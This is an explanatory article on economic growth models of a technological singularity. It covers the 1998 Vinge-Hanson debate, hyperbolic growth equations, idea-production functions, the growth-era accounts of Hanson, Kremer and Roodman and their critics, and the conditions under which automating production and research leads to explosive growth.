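# Economic models of the Singularity: how growth, incentives and law shape the pace of transformative technology

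## What an economic singularity would be

An economic singularity is a rise in the growth rate of output far beyond past experience. In the strict mathematical sense, output tends to infinity at a finite date. Most writing on the subject concerns machines that match or exceed human intelligence, because such machines could do the research that improves them, but the reasoning applies to any technology that speeds up its own development. The word was in use before economists took up the subject. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a conversation that his colleague Stan Ulam recalled in the 1950s, spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs an even better one, and so on.

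### The 1998 dispute over timing

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would then become much faster, since the new minds would build more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at far higher speed would open a similar gap over humans, perhaps "in the blink of an eye".

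Five years later the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on the claim. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on an email list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Most critics disputed Vinge's idea that people could not understand superhuman minds. Hanson and the philosopher Max More also disputed the speed of the change he predicted.

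Hanson, who published his own model of investment and explosive growth that year, criticized the feedback argument. He wrote that people who expect an explosion picture an engineer who makes himself 1% smarter, then uses the added intelligence to do it again sooner. They assume that each new 1% is as easy as the last. If the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, the task gets harder as he gets better at it, and his progress need not explode. Similarly, teachers cover the most valuable concepts first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Computer aids had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Hanson also distinguished the level of output from its growth rate. Faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper once, so world output jumps once but need not grow any faster afterwards.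 He allowed that growth rates may rise with the size of the world economy, but that process, if real, had been running for millennia and gave no reason to expect a break from the historical trend.

Max More accepted that human-level machines would come and that progress would speed up. He doubted that much greater intelligence would follow quickly, since human-level intelligence has not enabled humans to raise their own. He had even stronger doubts that the world would change within weeks. A superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results, find money, and work with people and firms that move at their own pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around the machines.

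Vinge referred More back to the evolutionary analogy on the question of speed and added little to it. He wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He also said he might be wrong if software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, in which case every tenfold gain in hardware would improve software by the same fixed amount.

The case therefore rested on the analogy. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the email list, read it as a claim that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking, and gave two pieces of historical evidence against it. Growth rates rose greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran no faster. Computers then became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much change in growth rates. Hal Finney, another participant, replied that computers might still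 have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. Hanson added that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its 1998 pace, output might double every two years, but he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be an economic singularity in the looser sense, since an economy growing 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

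Hanson thought one argument from the list came closest to a coherent case for explosive growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, supposed that computer speeds double every two years and that computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so the endless series is over within four years. Yudkowsky described this as an illustration of feedback that left out much that mattered. Hanson objected that if the number of people in computer research doubled next year, nobody would expect hardware to improve twice as fast. Economists can express both the series and the objection exactly in growth theory.

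### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which something rises in a year. Dividing 70 by that percentage gives, roughly, the doubling time in years: 35 years at 2%, three and a half at 20%. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. One equation covers both this case and the explosive one:

dA/dt = k·A^p

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, A is the level of technology (or of output, or population), dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, k sets the pace, and p measures how strongly the level feeds back on its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k·A^(p−1). When p equals 1, A drops out and the growth rate stays at k. As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1, which economists call hyperbolic or explosive growth.

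Take k = 0.02 and a starting level of 1, so that growth begins at 2% a year whatever the exponent.

| Years elapsed | Level if p = 0.5 | Level if p = 1 | Level if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6 | 100 |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The difference between the last two columns is modest for the first fifty years. Growth in the explosive case reaches 4% a year by year 50, 20% by year 90 and 200% by year 99. It becomes infinite because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With p = 1.5 that fraction is about 71%, so the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, and infinitely many fit into a century. Yudkowsky's series is the case p = 2, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. An exponent just above 1 also leads to infinity, but it takes longer, 500 years with p =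 1.1 and the same k.

Modellers do not take that date as a forecast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity will happen. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, as an exponential does when a growing population runs out of room. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, report that Chan and colleagues, who wrote a 2026 working paper on automated AI research, share this view. Vinge made the same point in 1998. He borrowed the word "singularity" from physics to mean a place where a simple model fails, and did not claim that anything becomes infinite. Usage still varies. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, define explosive growth as growth that is faster than exponential, and Ord shows that such growth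 need not reach infinity at any date.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola, now famous, to two millennia of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula put the doubling time at about five years in 2016 and at only half a year when 2025 ended, but reports that it matched the real figures only until the 1990s. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also didn't expect population to become infinite. According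 to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, he suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would keep it in bounds. The equation fitted well for a respectable period of some thirty years after publication, but nothing in it indicated when the fit would end.

### Where new technology comes from

The exponent p summarises a feedback without explaining it. For the explanation, economists use an ideas production function, an equation for the speed of technical progress. This version descends from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

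dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which one can picture as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent β, or idea difficulty, measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. It quantifies Hanson's point about easy wins. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the equation reduces to the earlier one with p = 1 − β, so any positive β makes percentage growth slow down. At β = 1, for instance, technology gains the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

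The exponent λ represents duplication of effort among researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; at λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be split into useful tasks that people can do at the same time and then recombine. The article also disputes the equation's assumption that each doubling of researchers helps as much as the last. Ord takes λ to be at most 1. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is 1.40, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they hinder one another. Li and colleagues use the same estimate for illustration.

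Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Technology grows at a steady rate when growth in the research workforce exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research. This happens when technology grows r times as fast as the workforce. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises 4% a year, technology improves 2% a year. Once the number of researchers levels off, the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero.

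Automation could break the dependence on human numbers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C, and let A measure how efficiently their software uses it. Doubling the efficiency then puts twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so R = C·A. Ord substitutes this into the equation:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = k·A^(1+λ−β)

The constant k now stands for δ·C^λ, and the exponent p is now 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that when r is above 1, each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

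Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee an explosion. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, p is 1.1 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, p is 0.8 and growth slows, even though machines do all the work. Yudkowsky's series requires λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that no work is duplicated and ideas do not get harder to find. In his 1998 objections, Hanson in effect rejected both assumptions.

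### Substitution and productivity

Modeling More's objection that fast minds must still wait for slow experiments and institutions requires a different quantity, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If a shop has ten pairs of shoes, extra left shoes don't add any pairs, so σ between left and right shoes is zero. Identical shoes from different factories are perfect substitutes, so σ between them is infinite.

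Most inputs lie between these extremes, and the critical value of σ is 1. Below it, plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose the standard formula has two equally important tasks, and machines improve one without limit while the other stays the same. If σ is 0.5, output never rises above twice its starting level. If σ is 2, a hundredfold improvement in the one task raises output about thirtyfold, and output has no upper limit.

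Technology has no natural unit, so economists usually infer its growth from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. If output grows 3% in a year, and extra workers and machines account for one percentage point each, TFP growth is the remaining point. A bakery that bakes more bread with the same bakers and ovens has raised its TFP. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management and any errors in measuring labour and capital.

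If machines could do every job, including building more machines, capital would replace labour and the economy could grow as fast as the machines multiplied. In a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would bring that increase sooner but might not cause it on its own.

Economists disagree about whether r exceeds 1 once machines do the research and, even if it does, how long the tasks that machines cannot do would hold back output. They draw different conclusions from recent figures for output, investment and market prices. They also disagree about whether patents and liability rules change the speed of innovation or mainly its direction.

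## The view that growth has sped up before and may again

World output took centuries to double in the farming era. Its most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Economists have read this record in two ways, and both suggest that growth could speed up again. Robin Hanson sees a few long eras of steady growth, separated by abrupt jumps to faster growth. Michael Kremer, a development economist, sees one continuous acceleration, in which a larger population finds new ideas faster.

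### Hanson's growth eras

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson identifies three eras of the human economy. He uses population as a stand-in for output in the first era.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, from about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
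| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry, in the last few centuries | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 |

Each change of era took far less time than a single doubling had taken in the previous era. Most inventions, including fire, writing and computers, arrived within an era and barely changed its growth rate.

If a third jump is as large as one of the first two, dividing today's 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Yet Hanson's article puts it at "somewhere from a week to a month". He does not explain the figure there, but an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), probably does. In the paper's preferred model, the industrial economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world as a whole doubles only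 every 15 because it is still partway through a slow transition from the older economy. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives about nine days and five and a half weeks, close to the published range. However, that calculation mixes two measures, because if industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, the jump from farming was about 145-fold, not 60-fold. The paper uses the measures consistently and projects a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

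The projection therefore depends heavily on how one models the last transition. A second model in the same paper adds several exponential curves together, and it allows a next doubling time of anything from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson posted in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. The two models in the paper fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. Hanson also tested them by fitting each to data up to 1900 and projecting the next century. World output grew 37-fold over that century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the preferred model, which produced the most dramatic forecast, predicted only 22-fold. World output has not moved towards doubling every 6.3 years since then.

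Hanson's confidence has varied. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. He also complained that the magazine had made his opening too bold. His draft said that the future economy "may follow" such a break, but the printed article said that he expected one. The timing is also uncertain, because it depends on how many doublings the industrial era lasts. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump is overdue, but if industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the jump comes around 2075.

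### Why the next jump would need a substitute for labour

Hanson argues that no improvement to a single industry could speed up growth this much. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of a rich economy, so even a huge gain in one of them raises total output only a little. Building things atom by atom would mainly make factories cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of American output. But wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and much of the rest pays indirectly for earlier work. A machine that could replace people in most jobs would therefore affect nearly all production.

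Machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing such a jump. Hanson explains this by picturing tasks as a landscape, where a task's height is people's advantage over machines at doing it. Machines do the tasks that lie under water. As machines get cheaper or better, the water rises and floods the tasks along the shore. People lose those tasks, but their remaining work becomes more valuable because tasks mostly complement one another. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands in the 1920s but raised that of machinists and car designers. So far the gains have outweighed the losses. But if a wide plateau lies just above the water, a small further rise would let machines take over many tasks at once.

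Hanson expected a plateau because he thought the cheapest smart machines would be computer copies of scanned human brains, which would be about as good as people at most tasks. The argument is weaker for machines with uneven abilities, since they would take over tasks a few at a time.

He gives three reasons why growth would speed up once the plateau floods:

- Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate.
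- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of workers would now fall with it.
- People improve a technology faster when they use it more, so a larger computer industry would also make computers better sooner.

None of this requires machines to be more intelligent than people or to improve themselves. Hanson also thinks wages would be about the same whether the law treated machine workers as property or as free.

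*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson's model of 2001, puts numbers on the argument. Output is

Y = A·L^a·K^b·M^c, with L = H + U

Here A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machine workers, U, which can fully replace them. The exponents a, b and c measure how strongly output responds to each input.

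Nobody builds machine workers while they cost more than they can earn. During that time, the wage is a·Y/H, a fixed share of output per worker, and it rises as the economy grows. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until they earn the same return as other computers. The wage then falls in proportion to the price of computers, so if that price halves every two years, the wage does too. People can still get richer if they own enough of the capital.

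To calculate the growth rate, Hanson sets a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02. He assumes that technology improves 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year.

Before machine workers: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Cheaper computers now reduce the cost of labour as well, so the weight on their falling price rises from 0.02 to 0.27. The economy can also build labour out of its own output, which shrinks the divisor and increases the effect of every other source of growth. Growth is slower if people keep some jobs, perhaps because customers like being served by a human. With a weight of 0.05 on those jobs, the doubling time is 27 months and wages rise with output again.

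The result depends largely on the assumption about computer prices. If they halved every four years, the same formula would give growth of about 25% a year. Hanson also assumes that investors can get new machine workers instantly. He defended the size of the numbers by citing his own forecast from historical trends. Its median estimate was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which did not happen.

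### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains how growth could accelerate without jumps. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors. For most of history, better technology led to a larger population rather than lasting gains in income, as Thomas Malthus had argued. More people therefore produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further.

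The mathematics is short. Let N be population and A technology, and let output be A·N^a, where a is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A·N^(a−1). If population always grows until income is back at subsistence, N^(1−a) must rise in proportion to A. In terms of growth rates,

growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − a)

If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, the growth rate of A is g·N, where g is research productivity per person. Substituting this gives

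dN/dt = [g/(1 − a)]·N²

This is the hyperbolic equation with p = 2. Using estimates for 37 periods since 1 million BC, Kremer found that annual population growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. If that relationship had held from 1960, when there were 3 billion people, the population would have become infinite around 2023, close to von Foerster's date of 2026.

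Growth can be hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find, although the simple version of the model assumes they don't (β = 0). Kremer puts 1 − a, the share of land in output, at about a third. At that share, doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people, who then do more research. This feedback makes growth accelerate whenever the returns to research, r, exceed one third, whereas self-improving software requires r above 1.

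Kremer also ran a test that did not rely on ancient population series. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania had a density similar to Australia's but lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and other mainland tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four surviving regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 24. This is good evidence that isolation and small numbers hold back technology, but weaker evidence for a particular growth curve, since it comes from a handful of places that also differed in climate and soil.

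Kremer's fuller model explains why the population hyperbola ended. Population can grow only so fast, while invention keeps speeding up, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. At high incomes people have fewer children. Further gains in output then make people richer without adding inventors, which breaks the feedback loop between population and invention. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Machines that do research could restore the loop, since the economy can use its output to build more of them.

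### Roodman's statistical fit

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for the same pattern in world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He described the work in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In his model, the growth rate depends on output raised to a power B (p − 1 in the earlier notation), plus a constant and random shocks. A positive B therefore means explosive growth. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the scale-driven part of growth by nearly half.

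Shocks carry forward in the model, so a plague or a lucky invention can change the whole later path of output. When Roodman simulated history from 10,000 BC, one of twenty runs exploded by 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The probability in the model that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

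That last number holds only if the equation is correct, and Roodman's own checks suggest that it is not quite correct. He fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its predictions with what happened. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. A correct model's errors would scatter at random, but these follow a pattern, which suggests that growth broke with the past in the nineteenth century and has recently been slower and steadier than the long trend implies.

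Roodman thinks the fit may indicate a direction, though he does not expect infinite output. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a large rise, but he also considers a collapse possible if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. He argues more broadly that economists find acceleration easier to explain than steady growth. Standard models produce a constant growth rate only when the modeller assumes some input grows at a constant rate. Population is the natural candidate, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. The steady growth of the last two centuries is therefore only weak evidence that growth will remain steady.

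### Doubts about the record

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, disputes that the record shows a long acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer had argued that random errors would make his pattern harder to find, since an undercount in one period exaggerates growth in the next. Kremer also found the pattern in three other data sets. But these are also estimates, and his argument about random errors doesn't rule out systematic ones. His figures imply population growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. Much of that difference depends on a guess about the population in the year 1.

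Garfinkel then took the figures at face value and estimated the exponent that Roodman calls B, starting in 10,000 BC and adding later dates one at a time. The exponent was not clearly above zero until about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, it was clearly above zero earlier, but mostly because of the single data point for 10,000 to 5000 BC. Adding the Industrial Revolution makes the exponent positive, but that would happen even if growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% since. A good fit to the whole record therefore can't distinguish a long acceleration from a single change in the growth rate.

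He finds a single change at least as plausible. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. A theory in which population drives invention does not predict that. Earlier economies also got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, which made it hard to raise production beyond a certain level until people learned to use coal. And institutions can hold growth down for decades whatever the population, as the contrast between North and South Korea shows.

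Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that the more reliable figures since 1500 show growth speeding up, and that a model of three separate exponential eras fits them badly despite having more adjustable parameters. He regards Britain's head start over China as noise, because an error of a few centuries is small in a model that covers ten thousand years. Garfinkel replied that a gradual shift to industry would also produce rising growth after 1500, so those figures can't show which account is correct. He is right about this, because the best data cover the one period in which both accounts predict acceleration.

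Archaeological evidence has not distinguished Hanson's model from one of continuous acceleration either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the early data are "pretty poor" and looks to excavations for support. His model implies that growth sped up smoothly between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the sudden creative revolution that some scholars had placed around 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembles much later ones. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but continuous acceleration would predict them too.

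Roodman replied to Garfinkel that separate growth eras would not rule out another acceleration. Hanson's eras lead to an even more abrupt one. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* makes the same argument, but grants that there is no strong reason for future eras to follow the pattern of past ones. Garfinkel largely agreed. He wrote that if growth has jumped twice, a forecast based on that alone should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. He still thinks the historical record gives less reason to expect an explosion than proponents of that view suppose.

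Two jumps may support the view that another is possible, but they provide very little evidence about its size or date. Roodman adds that Hanson's model has no mechanism. Taken literally, it implies that the industrial economy existed in miniature two million years ago and became visible only recently. Hanson suggests that a new kind of growth may be able to start only once the economy reaches a certain size, but his equations do not include this condition.

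Other economists find much gentler accelerations. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages, and that the amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these increases, the percentage growth rate slowly declines. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirm the additive pattern with further tests.

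The recent slowdown also makes it harder to extrapolate from past acceleration. A commenter on the article *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy grew about 6% a year in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings later. The commenter thinks the growth rate had never before fallen so much while the economy grew so much, and that the peak may be in the past. Kremer's theory predicts a slowdown, because births fell and the supply of new inventors fell with them. But that explanation also removes the reason to expect growth to return to the old curve by itself. Another acceleration would need something to replace the missing people, as Hanson's argument about labour also implies.

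## The view that automated research makes growth feed itself

Machines could fill the role that population growth once played in Kremer's loop, because a richer economy builds more machines. If they could do both ordinary work and research, higher output would again lead to more ideas.

The strength of this loop depends on which work the machines do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) works out the conditions and distinguishes two outcomes. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the hyperbolic equation.

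### When machines do the ordinary work

Suppose that machines can do every job in production while people still do the research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare this case with the present economy, where labour and capital complement each other (σ is at most 1). Extra machines without extra workers soon add little, so lasting growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. In rich countries that technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If machines become perfect substitutes for workers, output is instead

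Y = A·K + B·L

K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what a worker produces. A is what a machine produces in a year, which we can think of as the number of new machines it could build. Once there are enough machines, the workers' contribution hardly matters, and the stock of machines grows at the rate s·A − d, where s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the share of machines that wear out each year.

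Suppose each machine produces output worth its own cost in a year (A = 1), people reinvest 30% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows 25% a year without any technical progress. If research later doubles A, the stock grows 55% a year. Steady progress in A therefore makes the growth rate keep rising, which is a Type I explosion.

Natural resources could keep growth from accelerating forever. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5%. If that share stays at 5% and machines account for the other 95%, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05, because the stock of machines grows in line with output. Technical progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy with a fixed workforce and today's capital share of about a third.

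Scarce resources might eventually slow growth even if everything were automated. Trammell and Korinek do not expect that soon, partly because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the earth's surface. They also follow Hanson's 2001 model in arguing that rising wages will eventually make machine workers worth building, however expensive they are, as long as building them is possible. They therefore expect this kind of growth eventually, though not necessarily soon. Nearly all the extra income would go to the owners of machines, and wages could rise or fall.

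### When machines do the research

The result is less certain if machines do the research but people still make the goods. Output is then A·L. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more machines, so K grows in proportion to A. Putting these machines into the ideas production function in place of researchers gives

dA/dt ∝ K^λ·A^(1−β) ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is the same as for self-improving software, so growth is again explosive only if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. Here, though, the extra researchers come from higher output rather than more efficient code. Aghion and colleagues set λ to 1, so their model produces a Type II explosion whenever β is below 1.

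For the economy as a whole, r seems to be much lower. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. At that value, automating research alone would not even sustain exponential growth if the population stayed constant. With a growing population, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew 1% a year, technology would improve 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

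Growth could still surge for a time before that long run. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on information-processing equipment was under 2% of American output, so it had plenty of room to rise. Faster research would also lead sooner to machines that can do ordinary work, and once those exist, growth no longer depends on r exceeding 1.

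The value of r might also be higher for machines than for people. Extra human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system, which might reduce duplicated work. A laboratory could also copy its best AI researcher as often as it liked, whereas expanding human research has lowered the average ability of human researchers. Work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, cited by Trammell and Korinek, finds that correcting for that decline raises the estimate of r to about three fifths.

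Returns also vary greatly by field. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce behind it grew only a fifth as fast, which suggests an r of about 5. This estimate assumes the industry gained nothing from discoveries made elsewhere, so it may be too high. But it is fifteen times the figure for the whole economy, which may therefore be a poor guide to a feedback loop that runs mainly through chips and software.

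### When machines do part of both

Machines will probably take over parts of production and parts of research before they finish either. A simplified version of the equations that Aghion and colleagues use for this case is

Y ∝ A·K^α and dA/dt ∝ K^ξ·A^(1−β)

Here α is the share of production tasks that machines do, ξ is their share of research tasks, and the number of people is fixed. If K stays in proportion to output, it is also proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting that into the research equation shows that the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(ξ/(1−α) − β). Growth therefore explodes if

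ξ/(1 − α) > β

If machines do half of each kind of work, the left side is 1, and growth explodes for any β below 1. An r of one third implies a β of about 3 when researchers do not duplicate one another's work. In that case, even fully automated research (ξ = 1) makes growth explode only if machines also do more than two thirds of production. Automating production matters so much because it increases the number of new machines that each improvement in technology makes possible.

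Philip Trammell found and repaired a mistake in the published proof of this result. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a shorter correct proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. The condition still holds, but only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, equals 1. If σ is below 1, machines must do every task before growth can explode.

### The 2026 explosion condition

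Davidson and colleagues divide research into separate fields, because progress in one field can speed up the others. Better chips run more AI researchers, for example, who can then improve software. The economists call this a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in their model becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)·β_A) > 1

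The symbols have these meanings:

- f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of human tasks that AI has taken over in the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A).
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure idea difficulty in the three fields of research. The formula leaves out duplication, so 1/β is the returns to research in each field.
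- α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is labour's share.

The condition comes from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in the AI workforce. The size of that workforce depends on software efficiency, chip quality and spending on chips, which rises with output. A 1% gain in any of the three adds another 1% to the workforce.

If AI does a share f_S of software research, the original 1% increase raises research effort by f_S percent and eventually improves software by f_S/β_S percent. Hardware works the same way. In production, the extra AI workers raise output directly by f_Y percent. Progress in other technology also raises output, and higher output pays for more buildings and ordinary machines, which raise output further. This is why that term has 1 − α in the denominator. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the one that caused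 it.

The difficulty of finding new ideas is β_S = 1 for software, β_H = 0.2 for hardware and β_A = 3.1 for general technology. As in the estimates above, the hardware value corresponds to an r of 5 and the general technology value to an r of about a third. With labour's share at 0.6, the terms under full automation are 1 for production, 1/1 = 1 for software, 1/0.2 = 5 for hardware, and 1/(0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 for other research. The thresholds follow by division.

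| What AI automates | Sum under full automation | Share of tasks at which the sum reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Production only | 1 | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.54 | never |

Software research by itself is thus exactly at the threshold for accelerating growth. So is production, which matches the earlier result that self-copying machines give steady exponential growth and need some technical progress to accelerate it.

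Automation below the threshold also speeds up growth, because each round of feedback adds to the one before. If the sum is 0.5, an outside push that would have added 1 percentage point to the growth of the AI workforce eventually adds 2, and if the sum is 0.9, it adds 10. A column about the model, World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reports that automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth of output.

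In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. Output becomes infinite within six years. The sum is 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 1.33, so the small amount of automation outside software takes the economy past the threshold.

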